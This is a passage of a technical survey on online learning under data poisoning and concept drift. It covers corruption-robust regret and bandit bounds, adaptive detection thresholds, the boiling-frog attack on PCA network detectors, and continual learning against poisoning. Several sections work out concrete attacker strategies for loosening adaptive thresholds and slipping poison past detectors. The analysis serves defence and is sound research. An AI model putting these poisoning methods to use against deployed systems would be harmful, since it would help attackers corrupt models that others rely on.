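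For 10,000 items, the bound is 204DG with k = 0, 624DG with k = 100, and about 4,270DG with k = 1,000. The most any learner could lose is 10,000DG. With up to about √T outliers, the bound stays within a small multiple of its value without outliers. √T is 1% of 10,000 items but only 0.1% of a million.

No filter can avoid regret proportional to k. In the proof, each item pulls the model up or down at random. Among the first k items, either all the upward pulls or all the downward ones may be outliers, and the learner cannot tell which. Its average regret is therefore at least DGk/4. If an attacker keeps supplying a fixed share of the data, k grows in proportion to T, and the average regret per item never falls to zero. This matches Kloft and Laskov's detector, where a steady attacker causes a lasting displacement.

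Van Erven's group found that the average regret can still shrink to zero if the gradients come independently from one distribution and the outliers are its largest 5%. These assumptions may suit a sensor with occasional wild readings, but not an attacker, who can do harm with gradients of ordinary size.

Many models have no limit D on their parameters, and a little corruption can then do much more damage. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) gives an example with 400 items in which reversing 20 gradients in a row sends a standard learner away from the right answer exponentially fast. The paper's method clips gradients and adds a penalty on large parameters. With G known, it achieves a regret of order ‖u‖G(√T + k), up to logarithmic factors, where ‖u‖ is the distance of the comparison model from a default model. k can be either the number of corrupted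 gradients or their total error divided by G, so the result also covers small changes to every item. The regret compared with the default model itself stays below a constant however large k is, but the designer still has to supply k.

### Choosing between options when some feedback is false

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees the reward for that option only. A website choosing which ad to show faces this problem, because it gets no click data on the ads it doesn't show. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives click fraud as an example of corruption. A bot can search for the words that trigger a competitor's ad and never click on it, which makes the ad look unpopular.

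Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the total corruption C adds up the largest change the attacker makes in each round:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\left|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)\right|$$

Here r<sub>t</sub>(a) is the true reward of option a, and the version with a tilde is the reward after the attacker has changed it. If the attacker changes the rewards in 100 rounds, C is at most 100.

A standard learner tries every option in turn and drops one for good when it is clearly worse than another. It makes most of these decisions early, so an attacker who corrupts a few early rounds can get the best option dropped. The learner can't discover the mistake because it never tries that option again. If the designer knows the amount of corruption, C, they can prevent this by widening the learner's margins of error, but the learner then takes longer to drop bad options even when nobody attacks.

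Lykouris and colleagues handle an unknown amount of corruption by running several learners in parallel. In each round, their algorithm picks one learner at random to choose an option and learn from the result. The second learner is picked in about a quarter of the rounds, the third in an eighth, and so on. With a total corruption of 100, the seventh learner is picked in one round in 128 and sees less than one unit of corruption on average. When one learner drops an option, every learner that is picked more often must drop it too.

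Collinge and colleagues also combined a fast learner with a slow one, but both learners saw every item, and they used a clean validation set to choose between them. Here, random selection protects the slow learners without a trusted reference, because the attacker must decide whether to corrupt a round before knowing which learner will see it.

The drawback is delay. If the seventh learner needs 1,000 of its own rounds to reject a bad option, about 128,000 rounds pass in total before it does, and the faster learners may choose the bad option in most of them. The regret bound therefore multiplies C by the usual regret from learning. For two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, the bound is of order 2C/Δ when corruption dominates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

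*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the effect of corruption to a term of order KC added to the usual regret bound. Its algorithm, BARBAR, works in periods of increasing length. It tries weak options less often but never drops them for good. It bases each period's choices only on estimates from the period before, so a false early result loses its influence. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, the part of the bound that depends on C falls from about 2,000 to 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

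However, the constants can be large. With two options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the published settings make BARBAR try each option more than 10,000 times in the first period alone.

According to *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), a 2021 result by Zimmert and Seldin removes the factor K, so corruption adds only C. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) gives a bound that grows only with the square root of C when there is a single best option. That bound can't apply to losses measured in genuine rewards, which Lykouris and colleagues show must grow in proportion to C. For example, if one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, an attacker can make them look identical for C rounds, and the learner will lose C/2 on average by guessing.

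These algorithms don't need the amount of corruption, C, as an input. The designer still can't predict the loss, because the guarantee only describes how fast the loss grows with C, and C remains unknown even after the attack.

### What the genuine data must look like

The bandit guarantees assume that each option's genuine rewards come from a fixed distribution, so any lasting shift in the rewards must be corruption. Lykouris's paper gives the example of a restaurant that becomes less pleasant during construction next door. The paper counts the resulting bad reviews as non-malicious corruption, but they are accurate, and a recommender ought to learn from them while the construction lasts.

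*Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) likewise counts both changing conditions and malicious attacks as corruption, and proves that regret must grow at least in proportion to their total number. A designer can use such a bound to see how much regret the two can cause together, but not to decide which data to learn from.

Allowing the genuine data to vary more weakens the guarantee. In a contextual bandit, each round also comes with information about the situation, such as who is visiting the website. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) compares two earlier bounds for unknown C when rewards depend linearly on d features. The bound multiplies C by d<sup>1.5</sup> if the situations come independently from one distribution, and by d<sup>4</sup> if they can change freely. With ten features, these factors are about 32 and 10,000. The paper extends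 the better bound to cases where each situation depends on the one before, but the rule linking features to rewards must still stay fixed.

A single fixed model is also a poor standard of comparison under concept drift. If the right answer is 2 for half the stream and 12 for the other half, a learner can match the best fixed model and still be wrong throughout. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with a sequence of models, u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>T</sub>. The total distance these models move is the path length, P. As *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) explains, no learner can guarantee that average dynamic regret will approach zero if the best model can move without limit. For online gradient descent, the bound on dynamic regret is of order √T(1 + P).

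### Drift and corruption together

Some recent work allows for both drift and corruption. *LEARN* (2024) seeks low dynamic regret with an unknown number of outliers, for losses that curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) combines drift with occasional extreme errors, but these errors are random rather than coordinated by an attacker.

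*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies a setting closer to an adaptive system under attack, in which the true rewards can change every round and an attacker can also falsify the feedback, up to a total of C. The paper explains how corruption differs from drift. Drift affects all options through one rule, which is fixed before the learner chooses, while the attacker can tailor the false feedback to the choice. Regret is also measured on the true rewards, not the falsified ones. But the learner must know C, and if an attacker changes the feedback exactly as real drift would, the learner can't tell the two apart from the data.

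In *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out how large a genuine change must be before anyone can detect it. In their model, the mean of the genuine data may jump once, and each item is corrupted with probability at most ε. Their detector compares a robust average of the earliest data with one of the latest data, and reports a change when the difference exceeds a threshold. They require the probability of ever raising a false alarm to stay below a chosen level.

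Corrupted items can hide a jump below a certain size, however much data arrives. If the designer knows only that genuine values have a standard deviation of at most σ, this limit is at least σ√(ε/2), where ε is the fraction of items that are corrupted. This bound is 0.07σ with 1% corruption and 0.16σ with 5%. The limit is lower if the designer can rule out extreme genuine values.

For moderate jumps above the limit, the number of items needed to confirm a jump is inversely proportional to the square of its size, as it would be without corruption. Very large jumps still take several items to confirm, because a single distant value could easily be corrupted. If 5% of items are corrupted independently, only about one in 8,000 sequences of three items is entirely corrupted, so a few consecutive distant items are much better evidence of a real change than one.

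The detector can therefore separate drift from corruption, but only if the designer supplies a correct upper limit on ε, and the proofs cover limits below 9%. An attacker who controls a larger share of the data may be able to fake a change. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) notes that attackers may want to create false change points as well as hide real ones. The limit on ε must also hold at every moment, so the detector may report a short burst of attack items as a genuine change, even if the attacker's share over the whole day is small.

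## Thresholds that follow the system's own history

A fixed threshold rejects too many genuine items once drift has raised their scores. To avoid this, the system can recalculate its threshold from the data it receives. The threshold then adjusts to drift, but an attacker who supplies some of that data can influence the threshold as well as the model.

### Following recent scores

One simple rule sets the threshold, τ, at a fixed multiple k of a rolling mean of the scores, m:

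$$m_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,m_t+\beta\,s_t,\qquad \tau_{t+1}=k\,m_{t+1}$$

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the latest score and β is its weight. With β at 0.01, the mean covers roughly the last 100 items. Designers can apply the same test to the size of whole model updates.

The designer must decide whether refused items count towards the mean. If they do, one item with 10,000 times the usual score raises the threshold about a hundredfold. If they don't, a sudden rise in genuine scores can put every new item above the threshold, so the mean never changes. The centroid detector failed in the same way when its genuine data changed suddenly.

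Even if only accepted items count, an attacker can raise the threshold by sending items that score just under it. With k = 3, each such item raises the mean by 2%, so about 35 in a row double the threshold. Genuine items that arrive in between pull the mean back towards their own average score, g. If the attacker's share is ν and the system accepts all the genuine items, the mean settles at

$$m=\frac{(1-\nu)\,g}{1-\nu k}$$

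With k = 3, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data raises the threshold by 12%, and one who supplies 20% doubles it. Once the attacker's share reaches one third, or 1/k, the threshold rises without limit. A larger k causes fewer false rejections but also reduces the share an attacker needs to do this.

The system can also set the threshold by recomputing a quantile of recent scores. To refuse about 1% of items, it takes the last 1,000 scores and places the threshold at the eleventh highest. A single extreme score has almost no effect, but an attacker with eleven items in the window can set the threshold as high as they like. If the window leaves out refused items, the threshold keeps falling, because each time the window refills, the system trims the top 1% from data it has already trimmed. After about 70 refills, it refuses half of all genuine data, even if there is no attack and the incoming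 data hasn't changed.

### Holding the refusal rate steady

Rate tracking avoids storing a window of scores. The designer chooses a target refusal rate, α, and the system moves the threshold slightly after every item:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma\,(e_t-\alpha)$$

Here e<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the system refused the item and 0 if it accepted it, and γ is the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a target refusal rate of 1%, each refusal raises the threshold by 0.099 and each acceptance lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when the system refuses one item in 100. If genuine scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this happens at a threshold of 2.33.

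If the mean of the genuine scores rises from 0 to 1, the threshold moves halfway to its new level in a little over 100 items. The system also recovers from larger changes. If every genuine item suddenly scores 10, the system refuses 78 items while the threshold climbs from 2.33 to 10, and then resumes learning.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, obtain this rule by applying online gradient descent to a loss that is smallest at the desired quantile. They study forecasts, where the system predicts a range for the next value and counts a value outside the range as a miss. The same mathematics applies if a miss becomes a refusal. When every score lies between −b and b, they prove that

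$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{b+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With scores up to 10 and a step of 0.1, the refusal rate over 10,000 items is within about one percentage point of the target. The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if an attacker writes every item.

However, like the guarantee for conformal p-values, the bound does not limit how many corrupted items the system accepts. If an attacker supplies 5% of the data and the system refuses 1% of all items in the long run, it accepts at least four-fifths of the attacker's items.

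An earlier form of rate tracking comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method recomputes a quantile of past scores and adjusts which quantile it uses:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

The threshold is the 1 − α<sub>t</sub> quantile, so a refusal lowers α<sub>t</sub> and loosens the next test. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, the guarantee allows the average refusal rate to miss the target by up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 items and 1.8 points after 10,000.

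Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much the prices of 12 stocks would vary, and it performed well on all of them. They show four stocks on which a method with a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that after enough misses in a row, α<sub>t</sub> falls below zero and the threshold becomes infinite. With the settings above, 23 consecutive refusals are enough, and the system then accepts the next seven items whatever their scores. An attacker could exploit this by sending 23 absurd items, each more extreme than the last, followed by seven harmful ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this particular weakness by tracking the threshold directly.

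Both methods need a suitable step size. Gibbs and Candès found that a large step makes the threshold fluctuate, while a very small one keeps it nearly fixed. Their analysis supports a step proportional to the square root of the size of the shift, but designers rarely know that size in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a method that adapts as the size of the shift changes. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several differently tuned controllers.

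Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step to a tenth of the highest recent score. This works well when scores vary in scale, but it would help an attacker. One item scoring 1,000 would make the step 100 and raise the threshold by 99 at once.

They also add a second model that predicts the next score, so the threshold can move before an expected change. On electricity demand, this model learned the daily cycle and kept the predicted ranges narrow. Such a model could help a detector on a network whose normal traffic varies with the time of day. But it also learns from past scores, so an attacker could try to teach it a false pattern.

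### Tracking the limit on updates

Clipping limits can adapt to the data in the same way. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) train a shared model on data that stay on users' devices. They clip each device's update to a maximum size and add random noise to protect privacy. A high limit requires more noise, while a low one discards information, and the best value varies between tasks.

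Their method aims to clip half of the updates. Let b be the share of updates within the current limit, C. After each round, the server changes the limit to

$$C_{\text{new}}=C\,e^{-0.2\,(b-0.5)}$$

If every update exceeds the limit C, the rule raises C by about 10% per round, which makes it ten times as large in about 25 rounds. Because the rule multiplies the limit instead of adding to it, a designer can start far below the right value. On five of six tasks, clipping at the median worked as well as the best fixed limit chosen in hindsight.

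Aiming for the median also makes it hard for attackers to move the limit. If they supply 5% of the updates and always exceed the limit, it settles where the share of honest updates within it is 52.6% instead of 50%. If they supply 20%, that share is 62.5%. The limit can grow indefinitely only if attackers supply more than half of the updates. Each device in this system reports whether its own update was within the limit, so a malicious device could lie.

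Clipping many updates can distort what the model learns. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping at a fixed quantile leaves a permanent error, and shows that changing the quantile over time can control it.

### Adjusting the threshold after a mistake

The rules above respond to scores or refusals, but a system can also respond to wrong predictions. An early example comes from adaptive resonance theory, a family of neural networks that Grossberg and Gail Carpenter developed to address the stability-plasticity dilemma. These networks group similar inputs into categories and store a typical pattern for each. A parameter called vigilance sets how closely an input must match a category's pattern before the network updates that pattern.

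The version that learns from labelled examples raises the vigilance after a wrong prediction. Suppose an input has ten active features, the closest category shares eight of them, and the vigilance is 0.7. The match is 0.8, which exceeds the vigilance, so the network accepts the category. If the category predicts the wrong label, the network raises the vigilance to just above 0.8 and looks for a better match. If it finds none, it creates a new category. The vigilance returns to its usual level for the next input.

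This protects the old category without discarding the new input. But a false label can cause an apparent mistake, and the network may then store the corrupted item in a new category, separate from the old data.

In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) adjust a drift detector's threshold by comparing several possible responses. The detector computes a statistic from recent data and signals a change when the statistic exceeds the threshold, and the system then adapts its model. A high threshold therefore makes this system slower to learn, whereas a high acceptance threshold lets in more data.

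The paper presents three theorems. According to the first, detecting every drift at once and without false alarms may not give the most accurate model. A very small drift, for instance, may not justify an adaptation that makes the model forget useful knowledge. According to the second, no single threshold is best for every data set, model and way of adapting. The third compares the accuracy A of the best changing threshold with that of the best fixed one on a data stream D:

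$$\max_{\{\theta_t\}\ \text{changing}} A(\{\theta_t\};D)\;\ge\;\max_{\theta\ \text{fixed}} A(\theta;D)$$

The inequality shows that the best sequence of thresholds is at least as good as the best fixed threshold, because a fixed threshold is a sequence that repeats one value. The two can be equal, so the inequality doesn't prove that changing thresholds are strictly better, although Lu and colleagues describe it that way. Finding the best sequence may also require knowing the whole stream in advance, and an algorithm that changes its threshold at the wrong times can do worse than a fixed one. The case for their algorithm therefore depends on the experiments.

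When the detector signals a drift in a new batch of data, the algorithm runs three models side by side for a few batches:

| Model | Assumption | New threshold if this model predicts best |
|---|---|---|
| Early: adapts an earlier version to the previous batch | The alarm came too late | The previous batch's statistic, which is lower |
| Reactive: adapts the current version to the new batch | The alarm came at the right time | No change |
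| Unchanged: does not adapt in response to the alarm | The alarm was false | Slightly above the statistic that caused the alarm |

The winner becomes the main model. In tests, comparisons of one to ten batches gave similar results, and the researchers suggest three.

They added the algorithm to existing drift detectors and tested it on three real data sets and several synthetic ones. Most results improved, some by a lot. On the Airline data set, which contains flight data, replacing the fixed threshold of a detector called HDDM-W with the changing one cut the number of adaptations from 36 to three and raised average accuracy from 48.66% to 58.31%. On a synthetic data set called Sine, the accuracy of a neural network with another detector rose from 77.74% to 94.14%.

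The changing threshold also lowered accuracy in some cases. When the model learned only after an alarm, accuracy on Airline with the related HDDM-A detector fell from 55.62% to 52.17%. Four of the eight detector configurations did worse on Airline with the same simple classifier and setting. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to chance, since a poor model can score higher in a short comparison. HDDM-W had raised far too many alarms with its fixed threshold, so much of its gain may come from correcting a badly chosen value.

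The experiments contain no attacker, and the algorithm seems easy to exploit. Suppose the detector's statistic is normally about 1, the threshold is 3, and a burst of false labels drives the statistic to 20. If the following batches are clean, the unchanged model will probably win, because it has neither learned from the burst nor lost older knowledge. The algorithm then sets the threshold just above 20. A real drift that produces a statistic of 10 no longer triggers an alarm, and the threshold can't come down until another alarm starts a new comparison. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on drift detectors. It notes that these tools differ from malware classifiers in purpose and technique, so results about attacks on classifiers may not carry over.

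### Raising a threshold with items the system refuses

Under rate tracking, refused items are the ones that loosen the threshold, though they may look harmless because they never reach the model.

An attacker can raise the threshold of the earlier tracker, which has a step of 0.1 and a target of 1%, by supplying 5 of every 100 items and making each one score just above the threshold. The five refusals raise the threshold by 0.495, and the 95 acceptances lower it by 0.095. The threshold therefore rises by 0.4 per 100 items, or slightly faster at first, while the system still refuses some genuine data. Every refused item raises the threshold by the same amount, so the attacker needs to know roughly where the threshold is only to avoid sending conspicuously extreme items.

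An attacker who supplies less than 1% can't keep the threshold rising, but can still raise it somewhat. The attacker's refusals use up part of the 1% target, so the system refuses fewer genuine items. For normally distributed scores, the threshold settles at about these levels:

| Attacker's share of the data | Genuine items refused | Threshold in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2.33 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.57 |
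| 0.9% | 0.1% | 3.09 |
| 2% | approaches 0 | rises by 0.1 per 100 items |
| 5% | approaches 0 | rises by 0.4 per 100 items |

The rule can withstand an attacker whose share of the incoming data is no larger than the target refusal rate. Lowering that rate to reject less genuine data makes the threshold easier to manipulate.

After 1,000 items, the attacker who supplies 5% of the data has raised the threshold from 2.33 to more than 6. Holding it there takes only 1% of the data, because one refusal raises the threshold as much as 99 acceptances lower it. The attacker can use the other 4% for poison that scores just below the new threshold. If the attacker stops completely, the threshold falls by 0.001 per accepted item, so it takes about 4,000 items to return to 2.33.

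Tightening the threshold is harder for an attacker. If the attacker sends only ordinary-looking items, the threshold falls until the 1% of data that the system rejects comes entirely from genuine sources. An attacker who supplies half of the data therefore raises the false-rejection rate only from 1% to 2%, and raising it to 10% takes 90% of the data.

### The boiling frog attack

A rise in rejected data might alert an operator. A more patient attacker can send data that the detector mostly accepts, so that each retraining makes it more tolerant of the data the attacker sends next. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, call this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heated water.

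They studied a detector that watches an internet provider's network for floods of traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic on all the links varies most, and treats variation in those directions as normal. Its score is the squared size of what remains, much like the SVD score. Every week, the operator retrains the detector on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector flagged. Both the normal directions and the threshold therefore come from data that the previous detector accepted.

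The attacker plans to send a flood between two points on the network. In the weeks before, they send extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route, mostly when it is already busy. This increases the variation along that route, which PCA begins to treat as normal, so the later flood leaves a smaller remainder.

Rubinstein and colleagues first tested one week of poisoning on traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. The unpoisoned detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, an attacker who could see only the traffic at their own entry point got 28% of floods past the detector. An attacker who knew all present and future traffic got 38% past it. With 20% extra traffic, the detector's average performance was close to random guessing.

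In the gradual version, the attacker increases the chaff so that average traffic on the affected links grows by a fixed percentage each week. At 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15%, it missed more than 70%. To reach a 50% miss rate in a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%.

When the chaff grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of it. At 15%, the detector rejected much more in the first month, but the chaff it accepted distorted the model until the rejection rate fell to the same level. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that slower schedules are stealthier but take many more weeks to have the same effect.

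The researchers ran the gradual attack on simulated traffic whose general pattern stayed the same from week to week. The real Abilene data changed so much over six months that the PCA detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. The researchers consider stable traffic easier to defend, because the detector can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning when traffic changes. Since the simulated traffic was stable, drift can't explain the floods the detector missed, but the miss rates may not apply to a real network.

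Their defence, ANTIDOTE, keeps the weekly retraining and changes the statistics. PCA looks for directions with high variance, and a few extreme values can increase variance greatly. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. It also replaces the old threshold, which assumed normally distributed scores, with

$$\tau=c+\frac{d}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

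Here c is the median score, d is the median absolute deviation of the scores, and α is the intended false-alarm rate. The formula gives a quantile of the Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution and fitted the leftover traffic better.

If c is 10, d is 2 and α is 1%, the threshold is 21.3. If an attacker replaces 5% of the scores with arbitrarily high ones, the threshold rises only to about 22.3. If the threshold were instead a recomputed 99% quantile, the same attacker could choose its value. This method is harder to manipulate because it estimates the middle of the scores, where one attacker has little influence, and infers the top of the range from an assumed shape. The false-alarm rate will be wrong if the scores don't have that shape.

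Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE performs almost as well as PCA on clean data and much better on poisoned data. In one illustration, an attacker with full knowledge poisoned the data and turned PCA's main direction sharply towards the target route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. But a median resists chaff only while the chaff affects a minority of measurements, so an attacker who adds traffic most of the time could shift it too.

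Some detectors may be harder to mislead gradually. *Can’t Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examines how well autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal readings, resist poisoning when they train online in industrial control systems. The title suggests that gradual attacks have trouble succeeding, so how far such an attack gets may depend on the model as well as the threshold.

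### Limiting the attacker's influence on the threshold

A hard upper limit is the simplest safeguard. If the tracker's threshold cannot exceed 4, an attacker with a 5% share reaches that limit after about 400 items, and further refusals do not help the attacker. In the worst case, the system behaves like one with a fixed threshold of 4, so the results for fixed thresholds apply. For the centroid detector, where the attacker's long-run gain is proportional to the radius, an upper limit 70% above the usual radius allows about 70% more displacement.

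A hard limit causes problems when genuine data move beyond it. If the mean genuine score rises to 5, a tracker stuck at 4 refuses 84% of genuine items and can't correct itself. The guarantee on the refusal rate no longer holds, so a designer who uses a hard limit also needs an alarm for when the threshold stays at that limit. Setting the limit requires a rough guess at the largest genuine change. This is easier than choosing an exact threshold, but the guess still has to come from outside the data.

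It also seems sensible to let a threshold tighten quickly and loosen slowly. Ordinary rate tracking does the reverse, with steps of 0.099 up and 0.001 down. The designer can't just swap the steps, because their ratio determines the refusal rate:

$$\text{refusal rate}=\frac{\text{step down}}{\text{step up}+\text{step down}}$$

If the threshold rose and fell by equal steps, the system would refuse half of all items, and if the two step sizes were swapped, it would refuse 99%. Limiting the total increase per day avoids this. With 1,000 items a day, an attacker who supplies 5% of them could raise the threshold by 4 in one day. If the threshold can rise by at most 0.1 a day, the same increase takes 40 days. The system would also need ten days to follow a genuine shift of 1, and would refuse too much genuine data while it catches up. The delay is useful only if someone investigates in that time.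 The boiling frog results suggest that some attackers are willing to wait for weeks.

A stronger safeguard is to adjust the threshold only in response to items that staff have confirmed as genuine. The system still scores every item, but refused attack items then have no effect on the threshold. The confirmed items must be recent, or the threshold will stay where old data put it. They must also include items that the system refused. If staff check only accepted items, the tracker never records a refusal and the threshold keeps falling.

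The drawback is that the tracker adapts more slowly. After the genuine mean rises by 1, it needs a little over 100 items to cover half the distance. If staff check 20 items a day, that takes about six days instead of a few hours. Checking also has to be accurate, because the 1% limit now applies to the trusted sample. If more than 1% of the items that staff confirm as genuine are actually refused attack items, the attacker can keep raising the threshold as before.

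Designers can also give each source its own threshold and loosen it as the source earns trust. A simple reputation score counts a source's good items, G, and bad items, B:

$$\text{reputation}=\frac{G+1}{G+B+2}$$

A new source starts with a reputation of 0.5 and reaches 0.99 after 98 good items. This makes attacks through new accounts harder, since each account has to supply useful data first. But an attacker who sends 98 good items can then send ten bad ones and still have a reputation of 0.90, even if the system detects all ten. A source that keeps sending one bad item in ten can stay near that level indefinitely.

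If each bad item counts 20 times, a single one lowers the reputation from 0.99 to 0.83. This also lowers the score for honest mistakes. A source with 98 good items and two accidental errors would score only 0.71, and more data with the same error rate would not improve that. Giving recent items more weight helps the system respond faster when a trusted source turns bad, but it also lets an attacker regain a good reputation sooner.

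The hardest part is deciding what counts as a good item. If every accepted item improves a source's reputation, an attacker can earn trust by submitting poisoned items that fall just below the threshold, and that trust loosens the threshold for more of them. Reputation should therefore rise only when later evidence confirms an item, though confirmation may take a long time or never come. An attacker can also take over an account that someone else has used honestly for years. Limiting how far any one source can move the model, whatever its reputation, limits the damage from each such account, and the total damage then depends on how many the attacker can obtain.

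## Telling genuine change from poisoning

Limits on the threshold, on each update and on each source reduce the damage an attacker can do, but they also slow the learning of real changes. A system that could tell real changes from poisoned data could learn the changes quickly while rejecting the poisoned data. Its ability to do this depends on how closely an attacker can imitate a real change and on what information the system has access to besides the data it is evaluating.

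### When poisoned data match a real change

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study continual learning, in which a model learns from a sequence of tasks. Each task is a batch of data, and the system no longer has the earlier batches when a new one arrives. They analyse regularisation-based methods, which fit the new task but penalise movement away from the previous model:

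$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\left\{\text{average loss of }w\text{ on task }t+\tfrac12\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert_{H_t}^2\right\}$$

Here w<sub>t</sub> is the model after task t, and the matrix H<sub>t</sub> sets the strength of the penalty. When H<sub>t</sub> is near zero, the model fits the new task almost completely. With a very large H<sub>t</sub>, it stays where it was, which amounts to rejecting the task.

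The attacker poisons K of the T tasks. Hu and Duan prove that if K grows in proportion to T, no method of this kind can guarantee that the model's error shrinks to zero when the poison shifts the average of the data, even slightly, or adds noise whose variance grows at least in proportion to T.

The proof uses a model with a single number. Each genuine task gives a reading of the true value w* plus random noise, and the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every reading. If c<sub>t</sub> is the weight that the update leaves on the old model, the expected error after T tasks is

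$$E(w_T-w^*)=\Delta+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)\,(w_0-w^*-\Delta)$$

If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the model forgets its starting point and its expected error becomes Δ, the attacker's shift. Otherwise, some of the starting error remains permanently, even without an attack. Weights that let the model learn therefore also let it learn the attacker's shift.

The noise case is similar. Averaging T tasks divides the noise variance by T at best, so an attacker can cancel that gain by increasing the variance in proportion to T. If each of 100 tasks has noise with variance 100, the average still has a variance of 1, and the same is true of 10,000 tasks with variance 10,000.

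Hu and Duan describe the first case as a problem of identifiability, because the poison can be statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate shift. In the earlier example, the usual number of links in legitimate mail may have risen from 2 to 12, or it may still be 2 while an attacker supplies the same stream of messages. A rule that uses only the stream will learn the change with the same probability, a, either way. It therefore rejects a real change with probability 1 − a and accepts a false one with probability a. These two error probabilities add up to 100%, so moving the threshold lowers one only by raising the other by the same amount.

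### What the theorem leaves open

The definition of a frequent attack includes any constant fraction of tasks, but the proof assumes the attacker poisons every task, so it does not show what happens at 5%. If the designer fixes the weights in advance and the attacker shifts a random 5% of tasks by 10, the lasting expected error is 0.5. A rule that looks at each task before choosing H<sub>t</sub> might reject most of the poisoned tasks and do better.

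A designer may accept a detector that fails to converge if its error stays small. A steady attacker's influence on Kloft and Laskov's detector never disappears, but an attacker with 5% of the data can expect to move the detector by only 0.053 radii.

The theorem covers only updates of the form above, so it excludes systems that store and replay old examples. The argument about two identical streams applies more broadly, to any method that relies only on the stream. Old examples collected before the attack could show that something has changed, but not whether the change was genuine.

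Poison that adds noise of limited variance without shifting the average is easier to handle, because it does not look like a change in the average. Here, Hu and Duan choose H<sub>t</sub> to make the model less sensitive in the directions where noise would do the most harm. Their other defence is for attackers who poison only a few tasks but can shift them by any amount.

### Comparing each task with the one before

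How far a task moves the model can be a misleading sign of poisoning if earlier poison has already moved the model. Suppose the model starts at the true value, 2, and each task moves it a tenth of the way to that task's reading. Two poisoned tasks with readings of 12 take the model to 3.9, and a genuine task with a reading of 2 then moves it by 0.19. A poisoned task with a reading of 0.1 would move an undamaged model by the same distance.

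The task-to-task check removes the effect of everything before the last two tasks. It combines the model's last two movements, written u<sub>t</sub> for the latest and u<sub>t−1</sub> for the one before, using matrices F<sub>t</sub> and G<sub>t</sub> that cancel the contribution of the older model w<sub>t−2</sub>:

$$d_t=\lVert F_t\,u_t-G_t\,u_{t-1}\rVert$$

For a model with a single number, the formula simplifies to

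$$d_t=|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

where z<sub>t</sub> is the value that would fit task t best on its own. The genuine task at 2 that follows a poisoned task at 12 therefore scores 10, wherever the model happens to be. In larger models, the score makes this comparison only in the directions that both tasks provide information about. The system needs to store about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or 3 million for 1,000 parameters, though approximations can reduce this to a multiple of p.

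The practical version of the rule raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen multiple of its rolling mean. A high score shows that two neighbouring tasks conflict, but not which one is wrong. The system therefore discards both of the latest models and returns to w<sub>t−2</sub>, so it loses one genuine task along with each isolated poisoned task.

This rule rejects brief disturbances but accepts changes that persist. Suppose the readings are 2, 2, 12, 12, 12 and so on. The first 12 causes an alarm, and the system discards that task and the one before it. As printed, the algorithm needs two stored models to compute a score, so it accepts the next 12 without a check. The 12 after that matches the one just accepted and scores close to zero. The system then learns the new value, whether mail has really changed or an attacker has poisoned a run of tasks in the same way.

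### How the guarantee depends on the number of attacks

Hu and Duan prove a guarantee for a version with a calculated threshold in place of the rolling mean. For the single-number model with one reading per task, noise of standard deviation σ and a permitted chance ε of any false alarm, the threshold is

$$\theta=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\varepsilon}}$$

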